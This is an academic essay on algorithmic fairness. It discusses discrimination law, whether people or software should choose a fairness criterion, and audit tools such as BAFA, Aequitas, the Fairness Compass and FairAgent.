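Wachter and colleagues propose that software produce the same kind of evidence for every case and that courts interpret it. Companies could run the calculation regularly as an early warning, claimants would no longer need to pay for their own statisticians, and both sides would argue from the same figures. Conditional demographic disparity suits this purpose because, like demographic parity, it can be calculated without knowing who was really qualified, and it sets no threshold that a system must meet. Of the three degrees of automation, they accept measurement and reject the other two.

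The division is useful, but before the software can calculate anything, someone has to specify the population, the groups and the conditions, and these choices correspond to several of the questions that courts are supposed to settle. Reporting the disparity under several specifications would partly solve this problem. Berkeley could publish both the 14-point gap and the near-zero one, and a judge could decide which was relevant. Making one measure the standard also gives it an advantage over other measures. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned unequal false positive rates, which a court would not see in a report on demographic disparity unless someone thought to condition on whether defendants reoffended.

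Wachter and colleagues acknowledge a danger in the flexibility they defend. If the law names no metric, a company can try several and report the one that makes its system look best. The hiring firm, for example, would choose equalised odds. Wachter and colleagues fear that contextual judgement could become "runaway subjectivity" that favours would-be discriminators, and that the preferences of each system's developers could replace the judgement of courts. Companies also have nearly all the data, so relying more on statistics could increase their power. A common baseline reduces this danger only if companies don't also choose the conditions.

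### The American four-fifths rule

American law offers a numerical threshold of the kind that European courts avoid. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on selecting staff that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, so the hiring firm failed the rule with its ratio of 64%.

The rule is easy to program, and developers have built it into fairness software. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that it is only one part of the law on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In their view, computer scientists mistook this part for the whole when they named a metric "disparate impact". Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still matter, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. A firm that fails the rule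 can also defend itself in court by showing that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can answer that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. The 64% is therefore a reason to investigate the firm, but a program cannot determine from it whether the firm broke the law.

The federal government's interest in such evidence has since fallen sharply. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order required agencies to give such cases low priority and review the regulations behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then decided to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December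 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits, and several states have similar laws. An employer whose system selects one group at 64% of another's rate is now much less likely to face action from federal agencies but could still lose in court.

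### European standards for bias

The European Union is moving towards more detailed technical rules. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, and leaves much of the detail to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in late 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as setting out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and reducing bias. A related standard on quality management is further along, as its formal vote closed in June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The German standards institute, DIN, dates its English version of the bias draft to November. Its summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)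 covers both data and algorithms, and includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

That wording could bring back the problem that worried Wachter and colleagues. If a company's own specification determines which bias is unwanted, the company could follow the standard without addressing a disparity that a court would condemn. This will depend largely on what the finished standard requires a specification to contain. But if the standard named one metric and one limit, engineers would be settling questions that European law leaves to judges.

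The standards bodies' own authority is also in question. Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* lists legitimacy, along with feasibility and fundamental rights, among the limits of standardisation. To speed up the work, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation would have to wait for the next version. In 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to meet the European Commission to find out whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

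### Audits and changes in the law

The idea of unlawful discrimination has changed repeatedly. The Treaty of Rome required equal pay for men and women in 1957, largely because France already had such a law and did not want to be undercut by countries with cheaper female labour. The *Bilka* ruling added indirect discrimination in 1986. A treaty that took effect in 1999 extended protection to race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

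An audit program written in 1980 to check whether a company's pension rules treated men and women differently would have passed Bilka's scheme. It would have kept passing the scheme after the judgment, even though the scheme now needed a justification. Nothing in the software would have shown that its test was out of date, so a lawyer would have had to notice. An American program that raises an alarm at 80% has a related problem after 2025, because the alarm is no longer much of a guide to what federal agencies will do.

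A fixed measure is still useful because it lets people compare one year with another and keeps a disparity visible after a government has lost interest in it. The pass mark goes out of date soonest, because it combines the figures with a view of the law at one time. An auditor can limit this problem by recording the date of the legal standard and keeping the underlying records, as far as privacy law allows. If the 1980 program had saved only the word "pass", it would have been useless to Bilka's part-time workers. A record of each employee's sex, hours and pension rights would have given them most of their evidence.

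## The argument that people must make the choice

The case for leaving the choice of a fairness criterion to people rests on five premises:

1. Fairness criteria conflict, so someone has to choose between them.
2. The choice depends on values as well as facts.
3. The values are plural and reasonable people dispute them, so no calculation settles the choice.
4. Such a choice binds other people only if someone with authority over it makes it and can answer for it.
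5. An automated audit has no authority over the choice and cannot answer for it.

Therefore, people must choose.

The first three premises need qualifying, because a system can sometimes nearly satisfy several criteria at once, facts can settle part of the choice, and a question that reasonable people dispute may still have a right answer. Premise 5 matters only for audits that select a criterion. Mökander and colleagues design audits to test whatever coherent principles an organisation has already adopted, so the premise does not affect those audits.

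The conclusion also goes slightly beyond the premises. If software has no authority to choose Amsterdam's criterion, a programmer at a consultancy may have none either. The premises support leaving the choice only to people who have authority over it and can answer for it. They also leave open the possibility that nobody should choose, because the city should not use the system at all. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that abolishing an automated system will often be more appropriate than trying to make it legitimate.

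### Cannot choose, would choose badly, may not choose

People who object to software choosing a fairness criterion may mean that software cannot make such a choice, that it would choose badly, or that it should not be allowed to choose even if it would choose well. These claims rest on different premises, and different discoveries would refute them.

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
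|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot choose | Premises 1 to 3, and an ability needed for hard choices that only people have | Software with that ability, or proof that the choice doesn't need it |
| Machines would choose badly | Premises 1 and 2, and evidence that people choose better | Software that chooses at least as well |
| Machines may not choose | Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, and perhaps 3 | A way to give software authority, with someone to answer for it |

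People choose between equal error rates and equal precision without a common scale for comparing them. The claim that machines cannot choose often starts from the lack of such a scale, but this doesn't distinguish machines from people. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to name something that people can do and software can't.

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that current AI design makes no room for hard choices, in which the options are on a par. Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing to one option, which creates a reason to choose it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of someone who could spend her life with Tom, Dick or Harry, and who makes Harry the best partner for her by committing to him. Chang thinks machines can never create reasons in this way.

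Unlike a marriage, a fairness criterion mostly affects people other than the person who chooses it. An Amsterdam official who committed herself to the false positive share might give herself a reason to stick with it, but her commitment would not give a welfare applicant a reason to accept it. The official would need the authority to commit the city. Chang's argument therefore needs something like premise 4 to show who should choose a public criterion.

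Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks the difficulty begins earlier, because AI agents that optimise several objectives cannot recognise incommensurable options. Such an agent can list the options that no rival beats on every objective, but the list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. If one system finds 500 more errors than another and wrongly flags one more resident, both stay on the list, though few officials would find it hard to choose between them.

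This limit applies only to one design, since a program can also produce a partial ranking. Chang also thinks engineers can, at some expense, build machines that recognise hard choices and hand them to people, as she told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026).

Premise 3 weakens the claim that machines would choose badly. If reasonable people could defend either of two criteria, software that picks one has not obviously made a mistake. It could still pick a criterion that nobody could defend, or overlook a fact such as biased labels. How often it would make either error is an empirical question, and the answer may change with each new model.

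*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem as one reason to expect the public to do better than experts. The theorem applies when voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 99.9%.

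Real voters seldom meet these conditions exactly, and the same theorem could also support leaving the choice to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, which many people who argue from moral disagreement doubt. Having 1,001 copies of one model vote would add little accuracy, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

Better software would not refute the argument that machines have no right to choose between fairness criteria. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a skilled investor whose friend spends impulsively and buys risky assets. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) similarly distinguishes safety from legitimacy. A system could classify every benefit claim correctly and still leave claimants no real way to challenge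 the rule it applies.

It is unclear whether this last claim needs premise 3. Steingrüber and Baum think people who knew for certain which rule was right could justify imposing it by showing it was right. Stone and Mittelstadt deny that being right entitles anyone to decide. Each position fits some cases. Nobody needs a mandate to calculate the hiring firm's 18-point gap, but the investor needs the friend's permission.

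### Calculating with moral uncertainty

Some philosophers have proposed calculations for people who don't know which moral view is correct, and these are a direct challenge to premise 3. The best known is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, a rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) sets it out for an AI system. The system gives each moral view $T_i$ a credence $C(T_i)$, which is a probability that the view is right. Each view gives each option $a$ a score $CW_i(a)$. The system then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum:

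$$E(a) = \sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(a)$$

Suppose a city is choosing between two fairness criteria. According to one view, a fair system gives people what they deserve, and according to another, it puts the worst off first.

| | Credence | Criterion A | Criterion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| View one | 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| View two | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | | 6 | 6.4 |

Criterion B scores 6.4 and criterion A scores 6, even though the more likely view favours A, because view two puts B four points ahead while view one puts A only two points ahead.

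But these points come from different moral theories, and nothing shows that a point under one equals a point under the other. If the city halves view two's scores, to 0 and 2, that view favors B just as strongly by its own standards, but A now wins 6 to 5.6. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) compares this to adding scores when one theory uses "utils" and another "micro-utils". It finds no evident common scale for theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for welfare, and deontology, which judges them by duties.

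The city could try to remove the problem by rescaling the scores under each view so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With only two options, this method always picks the one favored by the more likely view, regardless of how much is at stake. With three options, one that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose someone adds a criterion C, which scores 0 under view one and 2 under view two, below B in both cases. Adding C changes the rescaled scores, and B now beats A by 0.88 to 0.6.

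A view that few people believe can also decide the result. Suppose the city gives 1% credence to a third view, on which B violates a basic right and scores −1,000, while A scores 0. With the other credences reduced in proportion, A wins by 5.9 to −3.7. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the rule for letting views with very high stakes dominate, and proposes alternatives that avoid this.

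Since fairness depends on the context, a city might want its credences to vary with the context too. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that some methods for doing this can override a unanimous ranking. For example, a program could rank A above B even though both views prefer B, because it judges A mostly by the view that gives high scores and B mostly by the view that gives low ones.

The rule therefore still requires value judgements, because people must first supply the credences and the scales. But it can narrow the dispute. In the example, B wins if a point on view two is worth more than 0.75 points on view one, so the city would only need to judge whether the exchange rate is above or below 0.75.

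Steingrüber and Baum point out that such a result is only as well justified as the rule that produced it. The rule may also provide the wrong kind of justification. A resident convinced of view one learns from the weighted sum that the city gave some credence to another view, but not why the city was entitled to impose the outcome.

### Authority over the choice

Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt separate questions about who holds power from questions about how they use it and for what ends. A defendant might agree that a bail decision was accurate and consistent and still ask why this person made it. On this account, accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone uses power, so an automated audit cannot gain authority by becoming more accurate.

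Some philosophers, including Raz and Arneson, reject this separation. They think power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would achieve them better. If they are right, whether premise 4 holds depends on performance, and software that reliably chose better criteria than officials would have a good claim to authority.

The friend's money example does not refute them, because the money belongs to the friend. No single resident owns a city's fairness criterion, and somebody has to choose it for everyone. Stone and Mittelstadt's argument from equality works better here. If some people decide for others who have no influence over them, the two groups are not equals, even if the decisions are good. Democracy addresses this problem by giving citizens equal influence over shared decisions. Money and education still give some people more influence, but Stone and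 Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

A hiring firm that adopts equalised odds may already have the authority it needs. A parliament has given companies the power to hire and fire within the law, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such existing powers need no further authorisation. They are concerned with new relationships of power. Northpointe, for example, gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial, which had been a matter for the state. Judges who used its risk scores were also exercising their old power in a new and more opaque way.

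A choice also requires more authority when people cannot avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. It coerces nobody if its user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, but it might if everyone needed that assistant to go shopping. A bank's criterion constrains borrowers less when other banks use different ones, and more when every bank buys its scores from the same company. People in Amsterdam who need welfare have no other city government to apply to, so they cannot avoid the criterion their city chooses.

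Steingrüber and Baum add that the people or organisations that set the AI's constraints do the coercing, and the AI is only the means. If software picked Amsterdam's criterion, applicants would still be subject to the city's power and could ask whether the city may use it in that way. Premise 5 is therefore misleading if it suggests that the software itself would have to hold the authority.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) instead defines legitimacy as recognition, the public's judgement that someone exercises power rightfully. By that definition, software could gain legitimacy if enough people accepted its choices. Stone and Mittelstadt object that the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct became known. People may trust an automated system simply because it looks objective or is familiar. A city needs public acceptance to keep a system running,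 but that acceptance is weak evidence that the city was entitled to introduce it.

### Answering for the choice

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, defines accountability as a relation in which one party must justify its conduct to another, and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. For example, if a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can ask why, and the bank may have to reconsider the case or pay a penalty if its answer is poor.

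A language model can write a justification, but unlike the bank, it has no money, job or licence to lose. Johnson treats accountability as a social practice in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* and thinks the current debate focuses too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight of an AI agent as a control, not a transfer of accountability. A bank that asks an employee to watch its software still has to answer for the results.

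Whether people can defend a choice they left to software is therefore more important than the fact that software cannot be accountable. Suppose an applicant asks why Amsterdam equalised the false positive share and not the false positive rate. An official who replies that pointless investigations should burden each group equally gives the applicant a reason to dispute. It matters little whether a program suggested that reason first, as long as the official has considered it and agrees. If the official can say only that the software usually chooses well, the applicant can dispute only the software's track record.

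Binns thinks that people may reject a justification by default if it amounts to saying that a neural network produced the result. But knowing whether a search engine favours popular or novel pages may matter more than knowing exactly how it ranks them. Similarly, officials can explain and defend a fairness criterion without understanding every step by which software selected it.

This also partly answers Pamuk's warning, in *Beyond Transparency*, that common ways of explaining algorithms leave the public dependent on others. Residents need some help to understand a criterion, but can then argue about it themselves. They may get worse at this if they never have to do it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* warns that an institution could keep producing safe results while losing the habits that keep its authority accountable.

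A further problem is what counts as an adequate answer. If the answer only has to meet the bank's own standards, Binns fears that accountability will become a rubber stamp. If it has to meet the applicant's standards, anyone can veto a good system. Binns's solution is public reason, which requires the bank to appeal to principles that all reasonable people could accept. Such principles could not justify a rental agency's preference for tenants of one religion, or a complaint from a tenant who lost that advantage.

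Public reason is better at excluding bad criteria than at choosing among good ones. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Rawls meant it mainly for constitutional questions, on which citizens agree more. The question of how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one crime is much more specific, and reasonable people will answer it differently.

Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a fair procedure instead of a shared answer. Wong adapts four conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for deciding which treatments a health service should pay for:

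- Decision-makers publish the criterion and their reasons for it. Wong would also have them explain in plain language which groups gain and lose.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and a broad range of affected people can test them.
- People can challenge the decision, and decision-makers can revise it when new evidence appears.
- Public regulation makes sure that all this happens.

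Critics say that "fair-minded" is too vague. Wong favours the philosopher Gabriele Badano's stricter version of the relevance condition, which would select the criterion most acceptable to the people who like it least. This directs attention to those whom the system may harm, but it requires someone to compare how strong different people's complaints are.

Software could suggest a criterion at the start of this procedure without breaking any of the conditions, as long as people examine the reasons, hear challenges and can change the result. Premises 4 and 5 therefore allow software a role in the choice, but they require someone with authority who is able and obliged to defend the outcome.

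### Legislatures and fixed rules

Legislatures often put value choices into fixed rules. A speed limit trades safety against travel time, and once a legislature has set one, a camera can apply it without needing any authority of its own. Such rules count against the argument only if it requires people to choose afresh in every case. A city council with the necessary powers could vote for a rule that picks the criterion, and software following that rule would carry out the council's decision. Selection by rule can therefore satisfy premise 4.

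Even with a rule, people must still answer for particular systems. Binns points out that legislators cannot foresee every way an automated system might develop, so a problem may appear only when the operator has to explain the system. The council would need to check from time to time that its rule still led to criteria it was willing to defend.

Delegation can also leave room for judgement. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of insurance, where the law sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, but insurers calculate the premiums. If a parliament can delegate discretion to a company, it could perhaps let an agency use software that weighs values itself. The insurer and the agency can both be held accountable, since the insurer can lose its licence and the agency's managers can lose their jobs. The remaining difference is whether anyone in the agency understands the software's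 choice well enough to defend it.

The instructions must also be specific enough to count as a decision. A law that told software to "choose a fair criterion" would leave the choice almost entirely to the software. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that citizens help to write and interpret a constitution for AI systems, which would give the public a form of authorship over those systems. That would weaken premise 5, but only as far as the constitution addressed which criterion to use. A general principle of equal treatment would leave that open. If citizens added a sentence that settled it, the software would be following their rule rather than choosing a criterion itself.

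Steingrüber and Baum raise the same worry about democratic approaches in general. People who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a system, and whoever fills in the details then imposes their own values. Democratic procedures also rest on assumptions that someone might reject, such as that every vote should count equally, which is a problem for anyone who wants democracy to supply a neutral justification. But if premise 4 required authority that nobody could question, it would rule out all government, so it must require less than that.

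### Choosing by lottery

If two fairness criteria are incomparable, a city might as well choose between them by flipping a coin. A coin flip has no authority and involves no reasons, yet people accept lotteries for jury service and school places. Letting software choose would seem no worse.

Chang replies that a coin flip is appropriate only for some kinds of choice. If the options are incomparable, or if the choice is hard because of uncertainty or vagueness, the relation between the options permits an arbitrary pick. If they are on a par, only an outside consideration, such as saving time, could permit one. A city would find this distinction hard to apply, because it would first have to know whether its criteria were incomparable or on a par. The distinction is also open to doubt, because Chang says that people facing a hard choice sometimes drift into an option without committing to it,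 and it is not obvious why drifting would be better than flipping a coin.

A simpler reply starts from premise 3, which is that reasonable people dispute the values, not that the criteria are incomparable. Most people on either side of the COMPAS dispute thought their own criterion was the correct one. Someone who regards equal error rates as a right would see a coin flip as a 50% chance of losing that right for no reason.

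A lottery between fairness criteria can be a fair way to treat people who disagree about them, because it gives each side a chance. Someone must still decide whether to hold it, which criteria to include and what odds to give each one. The people who make those decisions need the authority to do so, and they can answer for the lottery. The same could be true of officials who use software to choose a criterion.

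Even a firm that chooses between criteria by coin flip must decide how many times to flip. Suppose the firm with 2,000 applicants uses a coin to choose between System A, which equalises error rates, and System B, which equalises precision. A single flip would fully satisfy one of the two criteria, but if the firm flips for each applicant, it should expect to satisfy neither. The gap in precision would be about 16 points, compared with 30 under System A, and the gap in true positive rates would be about 9 points, compared with 17.5 under System B. Flipping for each applicant is therefore a compromise between the criteria, which the firm would have to want for its own sake.

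### Choosing without a mandate

Engineers and officials already choose fairness criteria, and few have an explicit mandate to do so. This does not refute premise 4, because people can fail to meet a correct standard. But it means that a company gains no authority merely by replacing a program with an engineer. Anyone who uses the argument against software must also be willing to use it against some human choices.

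Wong argues that people must choose between fairness measures because different measures serve different people's interests. A judge may care most about how many of the people a tool flags will reoffend, while a defendant cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Wong therefore applies the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through representatives.

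Himmelreich (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in the governance of AI in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. Himmelreich argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive branches of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They consider these arguments plausible at first glance but mistaken.

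Stone and Mittelstadt read Himmelreich as claiming that AI creates no new need for legitimacy where the state was already coercing people or where AI does not make coercion more widespread. They disagree, arguing that a new need arises whenever a new party gains power or the kind of power changes, as happened with COMPAS. But they agree with him that existing legislatures and regulators should do most of the governing. That seems right for fairness criteria, because few residents would want to vote on every threshold.

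Participation can also fail to give people any power. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public agencies have become very good at recording what communities tell them without letting it constrain their decisions. This is partly true of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which influenced the details of Smart Check but could not stop the pilot.

Even so, Amsterdam's officials had a fairly good claim to authority, because they worked under a politician who reported to a city council that residents elected. Northpointe's claim was weaker. Defendants in Broward County could not vote the company out, and according to Wong, it published its choice of fairness measure and its reasons after ProPublica had criticised the tool.

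## Software that recommends a criterion

Some tools now suggest a fairness criterion, which people can accept or reject. Many audit tools only measure the metric the auditor has picked, and much recent work aims to make that measurement more efficient.

### Measuring a metric that someone else chose

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a program that audits language models from the outside with as few queries as possible. It measures the gap in AUC between two groups. For software that scores online comments for toxicity, AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about men and 0.80 for comments about women, the gap is 0.10.

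BAFA first collects the system's scores for a small sample of comments and trains stand-in models that closely reproduce them. These models can still score the other comments differently from one another, so BAFA looks for the model with the largest gap and the one with the smallest, and assumes that the true gap lies between them. It then sends the real system the comments on which these two models' scores differ most. The new scores rule out some of the stand-ins, which narrows the range. Once the range is narrow enough, BAFA reports its midpoint.

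On a collection of news comments, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. The difference was smaller for an error of 0.05 (80 queries versus 452), and smaller still when the researchers audited GPT-4.1-mini on short biographies (148 versus 212).

This precision applies only to the AUC gap. Suppose a system adds 0.1 to the toxicity score of every comment about Muslims. The order of those comments stays the same, so their AUC does too, and the gap may be zero. A website that deletes everything above 0.7 would still delete a larger share of harmless comments about Muslims than of harmless comments about other people. BAFA could correctly report no AUC gap, and somebody would still have to notice that false positive rates were the better measure.

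### Fewer metrics to choose from

The choice would be easier if many metrics measured the same thing. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) tested whether this was true of 26 metrics from IBM's fairness toolkit. They used seven datasets, covering topics such as credit, reoffending and survival on the Titanic, and trained three kinds of model 25 times on each. They then used a clustering program to sort the metrics into seven groups whose values rose and fell together. They recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one metric from each matching group.

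The largest cluster contains eight metrics, including the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. It therefore combines demographic parity with equalised odds. The toolkit treats a gap of up to 10 percentage points as fair, so the invented hiring firm fails on selection rates but passes on true and false positive rates. An auditor who tested only one metric from this cluster could pass or fail the firm, depending on the metric. Metrics that are correlated across seven datasets can still give different verdicts in an eighth.

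Majumder and colleagues also think auditors can ignore two clusters whose values hardly changed between models. Both clusters concern fairness to individuals, and someone who cares about individual fairness could just as well conclude that the field needs a more sensitive measure of it.

Having fewer metrics does not remove the conflict between them. Majumder and colleagues tried a correction like Amsterdam's by reweighting American census data, and 13 metrics moved closer to their ideal values while 13 moved further away. They leave policymakers to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

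### The Aequitas fairness tree

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago. Before releasing it, the developers gave it to data scientists and policymakers, and both groups complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which ones suited their problem. The developers responded with a "fairness tree", a chart that leads users to a metric through a few questions.

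One of the tree's main questions is whether the decision will help people or hurt them. If it hurts them, as jail does, the tree leads to measures of false positives. If it helps them, as food aid does, the tree leads to measures of false negatives, because the people harmed are those the programme misses.

The tree narrows the choice but does not settle it. A welfare investigation is a burden, so in Amsterdam's case the tree recommends comparing false positives. The city would still have to choose between the false positive share, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. *Bias and Fairness*, a later textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, gives a practical reason for dividing by the size of the whole group. If officials cannot be sure who is innocent, they cannot reliably count the innocent. Amsterdam's labels were doubtful, so this supports its choice of the false positive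 share.

The guidance can also be wrong on a technical point. In one of Saleiro and colleagues' case studies, a city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. Because the intervention was meant to help people, Saleiro and colleagues compared false omission rates, here the share of people left off the list who reoffended. They found a rate of 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and reported the difference as a bias in the model.

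But the model could hardly have affected these figures. About 4.4% of the 400,000 people reoffended, or roughly 17,600, so even a perfect list of 150 names would have lowered the overall rate only from 4.40% to 4.36%. The gap came almost entirely from different base rates. In the later chapter, Rodolfa and colleagues warn against this measure for programmes that reach only a small fraction of the people in need. They recommend comparing the share of people in need who are reached in each group. Readers can check and correct such advice because it is written down.

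### One hiring case in the Fairness Compass

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer a longer tree called the Fairness Compass. They work for the insurer AXA, and their own example is insurance fraud, but the Compass can also be applied to the hiring firm. Suppose that the firm gave all 200 applicants a paid trial week and so knows who was qualified. Its answers might be as follows:

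| Question | The firm's answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy require better representation of a disadvantaged group? | No | The law and the firm's own aims |
| Should the criterion reflect different base rates? | Yes | Whether the figures of 50% and 20% are accurate, and whether the firm should make up for their causes |
| Are there reliable records of the true outcome? | Yes | Mostly facts about the trial week |
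| Does fairness depend more on precision or on the true positive rate? | True positive rate | Whose complaint matters more |
| Will the software produce a score or a yes or no? | Yes or no | How the firm will use it |
| Which error rates should be equal? | Both | How bad each mistake is |

These answers lead to equalised odds, which the firm satisfies. Now suppose the managers think that Group B's applicants went to worse schools and that the firm should help make up for it. Their second answer becomes no, and the Compass leads to demographic parity, which the firm fails. Or suppose they change only the fourth answer, because they want a selection to be equally trustworthy for each group. They can then arrive at predictive parity, which the firm also fails. The applicants and the decisions are the same each time, and the trial week cannot show which answers the managers should have given.

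Even the question about records, the most factual of the important ones, involves a value judgement, because someone had to decide whether doing well in the trial week meant working fast or carefully. The Compass also includes a question about "explaining variables", which are factors that may justify a difference between groups, such as working hours or, in the Berkeley case, the choice of department.

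The two trees can lead to different criteria for the same system. A COMPAS score can help to keep someone in jail, so the Aequitas tree leads to criteria based on false positives, and both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's fit that description. Ruf and Detyniecki's rule of thumb is that precision often matters more when a decision is punitive, which favours Northpointe's measure. But they also say that reliable records of reoffending are not immediately available, partly because the police may never catch the offender. When such records are missing, they advise criteria like demographic parity, which neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had defended.

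*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) concludes that people can use such a tree properly only if they already have some basis for answering its questions. Ruf and Detyniecki would probably agree, because they say that the Compass is not meant to impose one solution. The Compass automates the selection of a criterion, by rule, from the user's answers, but it leaves most of the value judgements to the user.

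In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, an interactive version from Carnegie Mellon University, Cheng suggests that users who have no answer follow both branches to the end and pick the definition they like better. This may help people find out what they value. It also reverses the procedure, because users now choose the answer to suit the criterion, and a firm may prefer the criterion it passes.

### What automated machine learning can contribute

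Weerts and colleagues do not think that software can automate fairness, but they expect tools that build and compare models automatically to help a good deal. A model that is fair in one hospital may be unfair in another, but the second hospital can run the same model search on its own data. The tools can also warn users when a group is too small for a reliable estimate, and build in sound testing methods so that beginners make fewer mistakes.

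Weerts and colleagues' most useful suggestion is that a tool should show the available trade-offs. Suppose a bank accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points between groups. A tool that searches for the most accurate model within this limit might return one with a gap of 4.9 points and an error rate of 10.0%. The bank would not learn that another model has a gap of 1 point and an error rate of 10.1%. Weerts and colleagues therefore favour tools that return every model for which no other model has both a smaller gap and a lower error rate. People can then compare these options as they discuss what they want.

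Their reasons for denying that fairness can be automated mostly concern what happens before and after this search. Somebody must define the problem before the search can begin. A city can build a model to find fraud among people who claim benefits, or one to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never claimed them. Nobody could learn from the first model's metrics that the city could have built the second. After the search, a judge may use a risk score in ways its designers did not expect. The best remedy may also lie outside the model. If a court sent the people the model flagged to a community service programme instead of jail, each false positive would do less harm.

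This argument is convincing for tools that receive a table of data and a metric, but weaker for software in general, because a program that could read the city's plans and question its officials might suggest the second model itself. Weerts and colleagues themselves hope for tools that prompt users to consider other interventions. They conclude that human experts must guide the process, but much of their evidence is about how narrow tools were in 2023.

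### FairAgent

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest a fairness metric. The user uploads a dataset to a website. The language model examines what the columns mean, draws on general knowledge about past discrimination, and suggests which attributes are sensitive and which outcome to predict. The system also suggests a method for reducing bias. The user can accept or override the system's suggestions. FairAgent then prepares the data, trains an ordinary model for comparison, and tunes a second one to be as accurate as possible at the level of unfairness the user has set.

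With a decision tree, the user answers each question and can see how the answers lead to the criterion. FairAgent instead selects a criterion by judgement and recommends it to the user, who can then reject it.

Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent on two datasets. One records the incomes of 48,842 Americans and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other follows about 27,000 law students and is used to predict who will pass the bar exam. The researchers ran FairAgent with five language models, all since superseded: Gemini 2.0, o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V2. They set a target of 0.05 for the gap, with a tolerance of 0.01, and tried both demographic parity and equalised odds with two training methods.

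In all 40 results, the gap was between 0.04 and 0.06. FairAgent is therefore good at hitting a target, but hitting it does not guarantee a good model. On the law school data, one version met the target for demographic parity with an accuracy of 72.5%, while the others were about 90% accurate. Dai and colleagues also varied the target from 0.02 to 0.09 and judged the system by how close the gap came to it, so a model with no gap at all would score badly.

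None of these experiments tests the recommendation. The researchers specified the metric for each run, so the results do not show which metric the language models would have proposed or whether it would have been sensible. The researchers also report no user study.

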